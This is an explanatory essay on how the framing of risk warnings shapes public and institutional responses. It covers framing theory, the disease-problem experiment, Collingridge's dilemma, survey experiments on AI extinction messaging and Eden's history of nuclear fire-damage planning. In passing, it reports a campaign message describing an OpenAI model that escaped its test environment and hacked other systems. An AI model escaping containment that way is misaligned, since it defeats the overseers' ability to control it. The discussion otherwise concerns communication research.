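# How the framing of early risk warnings shapes responses to new technologies

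## What is the frame of a risk warning?

An early warning is a public claim that a technology may cause serious harm, made before scientists have established the harm or most people accept it. *Late lessons from early warnings* (Harremoës, Gee and colleagues, 2001), a set of case histories from the European Environment Agency, dates the first reports of radiation injuries to 1896, and the first clear warnings about asbestos to 1898 and about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which thin the ozone layer, to 1974. Its closing chapter, *Twelve late lessons*, compares the date of each warning with the date of effective action. The gap was years or decades in many cases, and over a century in some.

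Domingo Jiménez Beltrán, then the agency's director, thought a lack of political will explained more of this delay than a lack of information did. He added, alluding to Aristotle, that how people perceive the world largely determines how they act. Framing affects that perception. The frame of a warning is its account of what the problem is, what causes it, who is responsible and what would fix it.

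A warning's frame is distinct from its factual claim and its tone. The factual claim is something evidence can show to be true or false, such as that a dust scars lungs or that a gas reaches the stratosphere. Tone is how alarmed the speaker sounds. A chemist who calmly calls a substance a poison and a campaigner who shouts that it is one use the same frame in different tones. A warning can make a true factual claim in a frame that leads people to pursue the wrong cause.

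### Entman's four functions

The most useful definition here comes from *Framing* (Entman, 1993). To frame is to select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient, that is, more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. Framing usually involves one or more of four things: defining a problem, naming its causes, judging the agents involved, and suggesting a remedy. In Entman's example, American news coverage during the cold war, reporters picked out certain foreign events, such as civil wars, as problems, named communist rebels as the source, condemned atheistic aggression, and recommended American support for the other side.

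A frame need not perform all four functions. But even a speaker who names only a problem and a cause partly suggests a remedy, because listeners will tend to look for ways to remove that cause.

Two warnings can report the same facts but frame them differently. Suppose a company sells a spray-on film that keeps fruit fresh for six weeks. Dust from the drying film has turned up in the lungs of 30 out of 200 fruit packers, some of whom now cough. The film does not break down, and a layer of it lies in the river mud below the packing sheds. It has also cut the amount of fruit that spoils by a third. Nobody disputes these three facts. Two scientists publish warnings that report all three accurately, but one treats the film as a case of dangerous workplace dust and the other treats it as a case of lasting pollution.

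| Entman's function | Workplace dust | Lasting pollution |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Packers breathe in dust | An indestructible substance is building up outdoors |
| Cause | Bad ventilation in the sheds | The chemistry of the film |
| Moral judgement | Shed owners neglect their staff | The maker sold something that it cannot take back |
| Remedy | Extractor fans, masks, lung checks | Withdraw the film or change the recipe |

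The fans would not reduce pollution in the river. A campaign to withdraw the film might take years, and the packers would keep breathing dust in the meantime. The choice of frame also affects later research, because a government that sees the problem as dust will fund lung scans, while one that sees it as pollution will fund sediment samples. Entman argues more generally that what a frame leaves out can guide an audience as much as what it includes.

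### The model already in people's heads

Entman places frames in four locations: the communicator, the text, the receiver and the wider culture, which he describes as a stock of commonly invoked frames. The person who writes a warning therefore controls only part of how readers interpret it. A point mentioned once in passing can stand out to readers if it fits ideas they already hold, while they can miss even a heavily emphasized point if it does not.

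The ideas that matter most for risk warnings are about how harm arises. A prevailing model is the picture of how harm arises that an organisation, profession or public already uses when a warning arrives. Such a model can miss some harms, as the case of CFCs shows. CFCs were fairly inert under ordinary conditions and, by conventional measures, less hazardous than the chemicals they replaced, so anyone who expected chemicals to do harm only nearby had good reason to think them safe. But the damage occurred in the stratosphere, and the European Environment Agency notes that the risk appraisals had never covered the conditions there. When an organisation has built its prevailing model into its routines, data and expertise, Lynn Eden calls the result an organisational frame.

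### Rewording a fact and stressing a different one

Researchers use "framing" for two different things, and evidence about one does not necessarily apply to the other. An equivalence frame presents the same information in different but logically equivalent words. Brugman's *Equivalence and emphasis frames* gives the example of "two-thirds wins" and "one-third loses". An emphasis frame stresses one relevant consideration rather than another. *Framing Theory*, an encyclopedia entry, describes emphasis frames as closer to real journalism than equivalence frames.

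The famous demonstration of equivalence framing is the disease problem in Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 paper, *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They asked students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 per cent took the sure option. Another group of 155 chose between the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, and under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22 per cent of this group took the sure option.

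The two sure options are one and the same, since 200 saved out of 600 means 400 dead. The gambles match as well, and each has the same expected result as the sure option (a third of 600 is 200). Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some reference point, and that each further life counts for a little less than the one before. Written with *v* for the subjective value of an outcome, this gives

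*v*(200 saved) > ⅓ × *v*(600 saved),

so that a sure 200 looks better than the gamble. Put the outcomes as deaths and the reference point moves to a world in which nobody has died. The same flattening now works the other way: 400 deaths feel more than two-thirds as bad as 600, and the gamble becomes the attractive choice. People also tend to give moderate and high probabilities less weight than they deserve, which pushes in the same direction under both wordings.

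The result has replicated well, though not every time. *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, the 2014 report of a project called Many Labs, retested 13 effects from psychology on 6,344 people in 36 samples. Ten replicated consistently, including gain-and-loss framing. David Mandel, a psychologist, objected that the effect might come from imprecise wording, because "200 people will be saved" can mean "at least 200". Joe and Leif (2013), in *Exactly*, a post on the research blog Data Colada, reran the problem with precise wording and still found the effect. Gaines, a political scientist, could not reproduce the original result during the COVID pandemic, when the problem had become far more realistic. Other teams working at the same time could, so it remains unclear when the effect appears.

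The disease problem shows that wording alone can shift a choice. Few people would defend this sort of inconsistency in themselves once they saw the two versions side by side. Emphasis frames are harder to judge. Entman cites a finding by Paul Sniderman, Richard Brody and Philip Tetlock about American attitudes to AIDS. A majority supported the rights of people with the disease when a survey question stressed civil liberties, and a majority supported mandatory testing when the question stressed public health. Because both considerations matter, someone who gives more weight to the one they have just read about may be suggestible, or may simply have been reminded of it.

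The warnings about the fruit film differ in what they emphasize, as do most competing descriptions of a new technology. Comparing a substance to asbestos brings in a cause, a culprit and a remedy, so it changes much more than replacing "saved" with "die" does in the disease problem. The 50-point swing in that problem therefore can't be used to estimate how much such a comparison would change people's responses.

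### Four outcomes of a warning

Whatever its frame, a warning has four possible outcomes, depending on whether the harm was real and whether people responded adequately and in time.

| | The harm was real | The harm was not there |
|---|---|---|
| People acted in time | Justified action: France's 1984 ban on TBT, a boat-paint ingredient that builds up in marine predators | False alarm that people acted on: the US response to swine flu in 1976 |
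| People did not | Missed warning: asbestos after 1898 | Justified inaction: the claimed link between coffee and pancreatic cancer |

A missed warning is a sound warning that did not lead to an adequate response in time. A false alarm is a warning of a harm that later evidence shows would not have occurred even without a response. By this definition, both cells in the right-hand column involve false alarms, but only the upper one involves a needless response. A needless response can cause harm as well as waste money. The measures against swine flu, for example, led to some deaths.

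Other writers define false alarms differently. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a 2013 study for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner found authors writing of "unfounded health scares", "eco-myths" and "regulatory abuse", each using their own criteria, often unstated. Hansen and Tickner count only what they call regulatory false positives, which must meet two conditions. First, the authorities must have suspected a risk and taken measures against it, such as a ban, a restriction or a compulsory label; ordering further study does not count. Second, later evidence must show with at least "high confidence" (67 to 95 per cent on a scale borrowed from climate science) that the activity did not pose the risk originally suspected. The coffee scare fails the first condition, because no regulator acted on it. How often early warnings prove false depends a good deal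 on which definition is used.

Some cases fit none of the four cells. When Hansen and Tickner wrote, they judged the evidence on long-term mobile phone use too unsettled to support a conclusion either way. Other cases are hard to place because the response worked. If a regulator bans a substance and nobody falls ill, it is hard to tell from outside whether the ban saved thousands of people or was pointless. This is the averted-harm problem. Missed warnings leave victims who can be counted, so their record is likely to be clearer than that of successes.

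### Collingridge's dilemma

The table can also be applied only in hindsight, because people who must respond to a warning do not yet know which column they are in, and with a new technology they may not know for decades. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described this difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* quotes his argument that in the early stages of a technology "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it. By the time those consequences are plain, control has become costly and slow.

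In the first year of the fruit film, its maker could change the recipe with some laboratory work, but nobody has yet thought to check the river mud. Twenty years later, what is in the mud is common knowledge, but growers have planted orchards further from the cities, shippers have given up refrigerated holds, and all of them will lobby for the film. An early warning is meant to provide some of that later knowledge while the technology is still easy to change. It has to rely on thin evidence, which also makes it easy to dismiss.

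Collingridge advised keeping decisions corrigible rather than trying to get better at prediction. He recommended holding several technical options open, preferring many small units to a few enormous ones, and avoiding depending on anything that would be hard to undo. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers constantly cite the dilemma but engage much less with the rest of his argument.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, argues that four decades of experience refute the dilemma in its starkest form, in which effective control would be impossible. New technologies often do harm in familiar ways, although the dilemma assumes the harm must be new. A new engine, for example, still burns fuel, and chemists know what combustion gives off and where the fumes go. Regulators have done best with familiar risks like these, although their controls often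 lagged behind the technology. They have had much more trouble with newly identified mechanisms of harm.

### Why new technologies attract borrowed frames

A new technology has no record of accidents or illnesses, so any account of its dangers has to draw on something else. The European Environment Agency distinguishes between risk, where the possible outcomes and their probabilities are known; uncertainty, where only the outcomes are known; and ignorance, where nobody has thought of some of the outcomes. Emerging technologies tend to involve ignorance, and research funding does not always do much to reduce it. David Gee reports in the agency's *More or less precaution?* that over two decades the European Union spent €28.5 billion of public research funding on nanotechnology, biotechnology and information technology, about 3 per cent of it on their potential hazards.

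Familiar comparisons can help people make sense of a new technology. *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the internet, which people once understood as a "superhighway". Between May 2023 and August 2024, the researchers asked Americans to complete the phrase "AI is like", and sorted about nine in ten of the 11,789 answers under 20 headings, including tools, brains, gods and thieves. Because the researchers asked for a metaphor, the answers cannot show that people use one unprompted, but they do show that many people choose from the same small set of familiar things. Such comparisons are useful to someone issuing a warning. Entman argues that associating a message with a culturally familiar symbol is one way to make it salient. A known danger also brings to mind its causes, culprits and remedies.

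This kind of borrowing can be sound. If dust from the fruit film lodged in the lungs and scarred them as asbestos fibres do, doctors could use the comparison with asbestos to decide what to look for years before researchers had published medical studies of the film. But if the film and asbestos had only a dusty workplace in common, the comparison would lead doctors to look for a disease the film does not cause.

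## Does changing the frame change what people fear or want done?

In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and company heads signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Soon afterwards *Nature*'s editors urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI was already posing risks. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to their editorial, quotes their complaint that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords also said that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from nearer problems such as cyber attacks and disinformation, although it did not rule out catastrophe.

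This objection is about how a frame affects its audience, and researchers call it the distraction hypothesis. Reading about extinction could distract people by making a biased hiring program seem less serious. Extinction could also take up an institution's time, for example if a committee with time for ten hearings spends eight on it. Experiments so far have mostly tested the effect on readers.

### What extinction headlines did to other worries

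The main test is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They recruited all 10,800 participants through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and balanced the samples for gender and ideology.

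In each experiment, one group read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a catastrophic risk, a second read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the texts would differ in topic but not in style.

Participants then rated possible harms. In February they rated AI's "capability", meaning how likely they thought AI was to cause a harm or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi later suspected that this question mixed two things, so in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. In June the researchers asked all three questions. The table shows the changes they reported for people who had read the existential-risk headlines.

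| What people rated | Experiment | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harms | February, 1–5 scale | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | June, 1–5 scale | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June, 1–10 scale | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate harms | February, 1–5 scale | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | June, 1–5 scale | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June, 1–10 scale | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | May, 1–10 scale | +0.36 | 0.37 |
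| | June, 1–10 scale | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | May, 1–10 scale | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June, 1–10 scale | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The P value is the chance of seeing a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect. The adjustment matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and testing that many at the usual 5 per cent threshold would produce three or four false positives by chance.

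The headlines raised people's worry about existential harms by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce worry about immediate harms, and in February that worry rose too.

Only the drop of 0.42 in May looks like distraction, and it just missed the significance threshold after adjustment. The drop did not recur in the larger June experiment, but the two experiments differed. Each person in May rated one harm of each type, while people in June rated all of them, and half the May sample was British. Chance is the most likely explanation, though I would not be surprised by a small real effect under some conditions.

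Participants were also more worried about immediate harms to begin with. In June, all the groups thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to, but they rated the impact of the two about equally. The article found no consistent evidence of distraction, which is a little weaker than what its title claims. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's press release, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

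Separate ratings are also limited as a test of distraction, because a reader can give both bias and extinction eight out of ten, while a regulator with limited staff has to choose between them. Asking people to divide a fixed budget between the two would test the critics' worry more directly. Hoes and Gilardi did collect rankings and petition signatures, but they based their conclusion on the three ratings.

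### Which warnings people say would move them

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that framing a risk as extinction can raise concern but is a poor way to get people to act. They advise campaigners against leading with extinction, though they do not doubt the danger. The four authors work in campaigning, communications and policy at the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and their stated aim is to mobilise the public.

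In October 2025, researchers tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the person picked the most and least compelling reasons to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. This method, called maximum difference scaling or MaxDiff, forces people to choose between messages, whereas a rating scale would let them rate every message highly.

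Jobs came top and children second. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second-last in most demographic groups, although 18-to-24-year-olds put it fourth.

MaxDiff measures only relative appeal, so the ranking of the 18 messages doesn't show how many of them, if any, could persuade someone to write to their representative. The test had no control group and did not measure whether anyone's fears or policy views changed. It therefore doesn't conflict with Hoes and Gilardi's finding that extinction headlines raise concern about extinction.

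Three messages are also a small sample of what a campaigner might say on a theme. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, did so badly that it lowered the score for the whole theme. Without it, mental health scored about zero, because people picked the other two messages as best almost as often as they picked them as worst. Unlucky wording could have hurt existential risk in the same way, but that theme did poorly across so many groups that wording is less likely to be the full explanation.

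The focus groups complicate the result for jobs. People cared a great deal about losing work to AI, but they rarely connected the problem with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain. In Entman's terms, they accepted the problem but supplied an individual remedy. A campaigner who wants new laws would have to persuade them that the problem needs a political remedy.

Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the weakness of extinction messages to people's reluctance to think about death, poor grasp of exponential growth and lack of personal experience to relate the danger to. They concede that they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI. They also note that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the 2023 statement, whereas searches for "AI suicide" jumped in August 2025 with news of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old. Searches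 for "AI regulation" rose too. But this news involved an actual death and was heavily covered, so we can't tell from the searches how much the theme itself mattered.

They hope public anger over nearby harms will produce safety tests, independent audits and liability rules that also guard against catastrophe. They admit that this anger might produce only age limits on chatbots. Such limits could protect children but would do little about an AI system that escaped human control.

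Campaigners may be able to combine several themes. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious played messages to groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who recorded their reactions as they listened. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the most persuasive case for guardrails began with current problems such as jobs, privacy and harm to children, then moved to an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, and finally to future catastrophe. An experiment could test whether this order caused the reaction, which these focus groups cannot show because they did not use random assignment.

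### More fear, more support for military AI

People who become more afraid may still not want the remedy favoured by the person warning them. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in January 2026, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. They asked how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from analysing satellite images to running a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention. They also asked about AI's benefits and its risks, including lost jobs, loss of control over people's lives, manipulation of voters and threats to humanity's existence.

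People who saw more risk supported military AI slightly more, although the researchers had expected them to support it less. With other attitudes, age, gender, education and country held constant, each extra point on the seven-point risk scale went with 0.10 of a point more support (95 per cent interval 0.08 to 0.12). The association was stronger for hawkish views on military force (0.17) and much stronger for perceived benefits (0.45). The fully autonomous lethal system was the least popular use in every country, but greater perceived risk went with greater support even for that use.

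The link between the worry and the support is a correlation, not a framing effect. The survey recorded beliefs participants already had, rather than assigning them to read a frightening or a reassuring account of AI, so something else may have produced both.

Jungherr and colleagues offer two explanations. People may think AI is so dangerous that their own country must not fall behind rivals who are building it. Or a high risk score may only reflect a belief that AI is powerful and important, and people who believe that would naturally take its military uses seriously. It is also possible that some people give high numbers to most questions. A survey taken at one moment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

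If the explanation about rivals is even partly right, convincing people that AI is dangerous doesn't settle what they will want done about it. Listeners who blame reckless companies may want regulation, those who blame hostile states may want a bigger military programme, and some may want both. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, found that people who perceived high risk from AI were more supportive of regulating it. This is also a correlation, but together the two surveys suggest that fear of AI doesn't commit people to one remedy.

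A randomized experiment gives firmer evidence that a frame can change what people want done. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) showed 2,142 Americans messages that presented AI's environmental effects as either good or bad. The positive messages made people more optimistic about those effects, less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for adopting AI. Because the messages were about the environment, the result is only indirect evidence about extinction warnings.

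### Racing China, or making AI safe

American politicians often describe AI as a race with China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) documents how officials use this frame to argue for light regulation, and quotes Senator Ted Cruz's view that America should out-innovate China and avoid burdening developers with European-style rules. Polls suggest that the public accepts part of this frame but not the call for light regulation.

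RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reported that 72 per cent of 2,000 Americans rated the importance of their country's leadership in AI at six or more out of ten, on a question that mentioned no trade-off. In Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), where voters had to choose, a majority preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reported a similar preference in a poll for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations with an interest in the result.

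These pollsters asked different people different questions at different times. They did not randomly assign a race frame to some people and a safety frame to others, so the gap between their results doesn't measure the effect of framing. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* comes closer to a controlled comparison because it used a conjoint experiment, in which people judge invented policies whose features vary at random. On average, participants favoured safety over innovation and international over national regulation. The results show which policies people prefer once they see the options, but not how a speech about China would change those preferences.

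The alternative offered in a survey question can greatly change how many people support a ban. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, surveyed 1,007 likely American voters in June 2026 for its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026). *The AI Safety Majority*, its account of the results, reports that 57 per cent backed a ban on a local data centre when the alternative was to build it with no AI-specific rules, but only 38 per cent did when the alternative came with mandatory safeguards. The second question offers voters a different policy, so it is sensible for them to change their answer, although the institute describes the questions as two framings of the same ban. A majority supported federal oversight of advanced AI under all eight wordings, with support ranging from 59 to 78 per cent.

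GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes an earlier survey experiment that tested messages about a U.S.-China arms race. The paper concluded that explaining the dangers of such a race requires explaining the policy trade-offs.

The effect of the nuclear comparison is harder to assess. The Center for AI Safety's statement mentions nuclear war, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 70 per cent of 1,001 American voters agreed with the statement in a July 2023 poll. Everyone in that poll saw the same sentence, so the result cannot show how much the comparison contributed to their agreement. To measure that, pollsters would have to give half the sample a version without the comparison.

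### What a short survey cannot show

Most of these experiments measure people's reactions to a few lines of text minutes after they read them. The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes three experiments on AI bias with 7,867 American adults, who had to keep a short message on screen for at least 30 seconds before answering questions. A person who follows the news may see the same frame hundreds of times over several years. Repetition could strengthen the frame's effect or make people tire of it, and a single reading provides little evidence about which is more likely.

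It is harder to find a fair comparison group when studying longer exposure. In March 2026, 89 people completed surveys before and after a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on AI extinction risk. The event included a talk, a two-sided conversation and questions. Afterwards, the median participant put the probability of existential catastrophe at 70 per cent. But people who choose to attend such an event are unlikely to be typical, and there was no randomly chosen control group.

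Hoes and Gilardi gave each group one kind of story, but a newspaper reader may see an extinction warning, a company's denial and a report on biased software on the same day. A new experiment could show people two or three competing frames together and follow up a month later. The original experiment should also be repeated now, because its participants answered in 2024, two years before the OpenAI incident that Engagious used in its messages, and a real event may make the same headline more believable.

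Saying you support a policy is easier than acting on it, so Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) recorded signatures on real Change.org petitions as well as opinions in their experiment on AI and jobs, which involved 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. A signature is better evidence than a stated intention, although signing takes much less effort than attending a meeting or changing one's vote.

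### Testing distraction in institutions

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's results count against simple distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention. It also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. This could happen even if the public stayed as worried about those harms as before, because members of the public do not set parliamentary committees' agendas, allocate research grants or choose front-page stories.

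Researchers could test whether extinction warnings draw attention away from present harms by counting the hearing time, grants and news articles devoted to those harms before and after a sudden burst of warnings, such as the one in May 2023. Both the amount and the share would matter. If a newspaper goes from 100 articles on AI a month to 300, and its articles on present harms rise from 60 to 90, their share falls from 60 to 30 per cent even though readers get more of them. But if a committee holds a fixed number of hearings, a falling share means less time for present harms.

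Counting alone would not establish the cause. The American executive order on AI of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, so the extinction statement five months earlier had not removed those subjects from the agenda. But nobody knows what officials would have written without the statement. Comparing similar committees, funders or newspapers that had received different amounts of extinction messaging would help. Interviews could also show whether officials and editors dropped one subject to make room for another. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) combined 57 interviews with AI professionals and an analysis of millions of newspaper articles and social media posts to trace how people use competing frames. It did not test for distraction, but researchers could adapt its approach.

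The cleanest test would randomise which briefings officials receive. Researchers could send legislative offices briefings of equal length on extinction, on present harms or on both, then record which meetings the offices accepted, which questions legislators asked and which amendments they proposed. In a similar trial, grant-makers could read different briefings and then divide a fixed sum among the same set of proposals. If those who read about extinction gave less to work on bias than those who read nothing about AI risk, that would be direct evidence that warnings about extinction distract from present harms.

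## How can an organisation's working model hide a danger from it?

Even well-briefed officials can overlook a danger if their methods of measuring harm leave it out. Lynn Eden, a researcher at Stanford University, investigated one such case in *Whole World on Fire* (2004). For more than half a century, American war planners calculated the damage that nuclear weapons would do by blast but not by fire, even though fire had destroyed much of Hiroshima in 1945.

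Lynn Eden argues that an organisation can miss a danger because of its organisational frame. In *Whole World on Fire*, she writes that such a frame determines "what counts as problems, how problems are represented", which strategies to try and what a solution must look like (quoted in Hughes, 2006, *Comments on Lynn Eden's Whole World on Fire*). In *Response to My Critics*, Eden (2006) points out that the frame affects which problems anyone works on in the first place, unlike the wording in Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem.

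### How planners came to count only blast

The US Air Force entered the nuclear age with a doctrine of precision bombing, which meant destroying chosen military and industrial targets. American crews had burned Tokyo and other Japanese cities during the war, but the doctrine survived. To destroy a particular factory, a planner needs to know how much pressure will knock it down and how far from the explosion that pressure will reach. CISAC's *Whole World on Fire*, a summary of the book from Eden's research centre at Stanford, describes how the doctrine led to very good predictions of blast but added little to the organisation's knowledge of fire. The gap widened because, among experts outside the military, the civil engineers who measured blast effects had more standing than the fire engineers who studied how cities burn.

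Analysts did consider fire, but soon after the war they concluded that it was unpredictable because it depended on too many things, such as the wind, the visibility and the time of year. Hughes accepts that they based this view on experiments and observation. But he thinks their training also inclined them towards whatever they could quantify, and that they neglected case histories such as Hamburg, where an air raid in July 1943 burned out more than five square miles within six hours.

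That early conclusion discouraged the work that might have overturned it. The Pentagon had procedures for calculating blast damage and employed people who could use and refine them. It had no procedure for fire damage, so it had less reason to hire people who understood fire or to pay for better data. Over the years its blast predictions improved, while its fire predictions did not. This difference was partly a result of what the organisation had chosen to study, but planners could easily mistake it for a fact about fire.

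Experience could not correct them, because nobody fought a nuclear war. Bakich, in a review also called *Whole World on Fire*, notes that organisations become much less able to change such routines when the drawbacks of keeping them are small or slow to appear. The way officers presented the war plan also discouraged awkward questions. Eden describes briefings in which they gave the results as percentages of each type of target destroyed. At one, an audience member asked how many people the plan would kill. The briefer answered that they were talking about "counter-military operations" and carried on.

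### How much the omission mattered

Eden estimates that the weapons could be two to five times as lethal as the planners' models predicted. Fire does not have to reach much further than blast to produce a gap this large, because area grows with the square of distance. If blast destroyed everything within 4 kilometres of an explosion and fire destroyed everything within 6, the fire would cover 2.25 times the area.

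The gap also tends to widen as weapons get bigger. In clear air, the distance at which an explosion's heat can set a building alight increases roughly with the square root of the energy released, because the heat spreads over the surface of a growing sphere. The distance at which the blast reaches a given pressure increases only with the cube root. A weapon a hundred times as powerful therefore ignites buildings up to ten times as far away, but knocks them down only about 4.6 times as far away. Haze reduces the tenfold increase, though usually not enough to close the gap.

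A planner who has to be sure of destroying a factory can reasonably leave fire out of his estimate and count only the effects he can rely on. But the same figures would understate civilian deaths for a president considering a limited strike, so a cautious estimate for him would include fire. The omission also affected what the country bought. CISAC reports Eden's finding that the United States built far more warheads, and far more destructive ones, than its war plans required.

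### The attempt to include fire

In the 1980s, the physicist Harold Brode led a group at the Pacific-Sierra Research Corporation that worked on fire prediction under government contracts. Researchers who considered firestorms unpredictable had used what Eden calls percolation models, in which fire passes from one point to the next, so small local details can change the outcome. Brode's group instead analysed a mass fire across a whole region at once. Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argued that the older models were wrong because they worked on too small a scale.

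In Eden's summary, Brode and Postol concluded that if higher-yield weapons exploded in or near cities, fire damage would probably extend further than blast damage in most weather, including most rain, fog and snow. They also concluded that planners could predict fire damage about as well as blast damage.

The group won over some insiders, and officials nearly added fire to the war plan in the early 1990s. But in 1992 they decided not to rethink the matter. Eden saw no evidence that the decision reflected the views of President George H. W. Bush's administration, since presidential directives left the military wide freedom over such details. She wrote in 2006 that those who wanted to include fire had lost, and that this had not changed.

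### Was it a frame, or could nobody predict fire?

Zimmerman (2005), reviewing Eden's *Whole World on Fire* in *Physics Today*, gives a simpler explanation. He says planners left out fire because they had no reliable way to calculate it during the Second World War and the early cold war, and suitable algorithms did not appear until the 1980s. He also objects that Eden compares blast and fire for bombs that explode at ground level, although almost any skilled planner would choose an explosion in the air, which does more blast damage. He adds that her map of Hiroshima leaves out the area damaged by blast, which he says was far larger than the area that burned.

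But Zimmerman writes that when he first studied the subject, in 1980, he learned that the largest weapons are useful mainly for starting fires. The physicist Hans Bethe had made the same point before anyone had designed a hydrogen bomb. So Zimmerman and Eden agree that experts knew about fire, but disagree about why planners left it out of their calculations.

The two explanations are hard to tell apart for the years before Brode's work. An organisation would leave out fire damage whether it couldn't calculate it or had never put much effort into trying. The late arrival of the algorithms fits both explanations, because a frame that directs money towards blast would also delay research on fire.

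The 1992 decision is better evidence for Eden's argument. If the lack of a method had been the only obstacle, officials should have been willing to use one when it arrived, though they may have honestly doubted that it worked. Hugh Gusterson, another of Eden's critics, suggested that Brode's team had borrowed computer code and used adjustable "fudge factors" to apply it to conditions that nobody understood well. Eden looked into this only after writing the book. Her preliminary research suggested that such adjustments matter less in studies of weapons effects than in weapons design, because effects researchers are trying to understand the physics in detail rather than to make a device work.

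Zimmerman thought Eden was alleging a conspiracy to hide the horror of nuclear war. Eden's *Response to My Critics* contradicts that reading, although it answers Gusterson, Hughes and the sociologist Renee Anspach rather than Zimmerman. She had found no particular sensitivity within the military about fire, and no fear that the details of the calculations would reach the public. Hughes suspected that moral repugnance had played a larger part than she allowed, and she accepted that a closer study of senior Air Force officers might reveal more of it. Zimmerman himself saw bureaucratic inertia at work, which is close to what Eden describes.

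Eden first planned to stay neutral on the physics and explain why two groups of experts saw fire so differently. She changed her mind because Brode and Postol had convinced her, and because she thought a neutral account would leave readers asking why it mattered. She admits that this was a risk and that Brode and Postol may turn out to be wrong about the physics. If they are, the planners were right to leave fire out, though partly by luck, since they had done so long before anyone could check. The history of doctrine, money and expertise would still explain why the planners knew so much more about blast. Eden's case is weaker as proof that the frame alone kept fire out of the plan once a method existed.

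### When the frame makes a threat look bigger

A frame can also exaggerate a danger. Biologists left biological warfare off the agenda of their 1975 conference on genetic engineering at Asilomar, in California, but by the early 2000s American officials saw many advances in biology as potential weapons. In *Framing biosecurity*, Kathleen Vogel (2008) argues that one dominant way of thinking, which she calls the "biotech revolution" model, lay behind the policies that followed the attacks of September 2001. She contrasts it with what she later called a biosocial frame, which leads to different remedies.

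| | Biotech revolution frame | Biosocial frame |
|---|---|---|
| What spreads the threat | Published methods and better, cheaper tools | Experienced people who work together and train others |
| What holds it back | Limited access to knowledge and materials | The need for hands-on skill, teamwork, time and money |
| What analysts should study | What a new technique makes possible | What a particular group is able to do |
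| Likely remedy | Restrict the technology and guard the pathogens | Stop hostile groups from acquiring expertise |

Much of the skill in the right-hand column is tacit knowledge, which people find hard to put into words and usually learn by practice or by working beside someone who has it.

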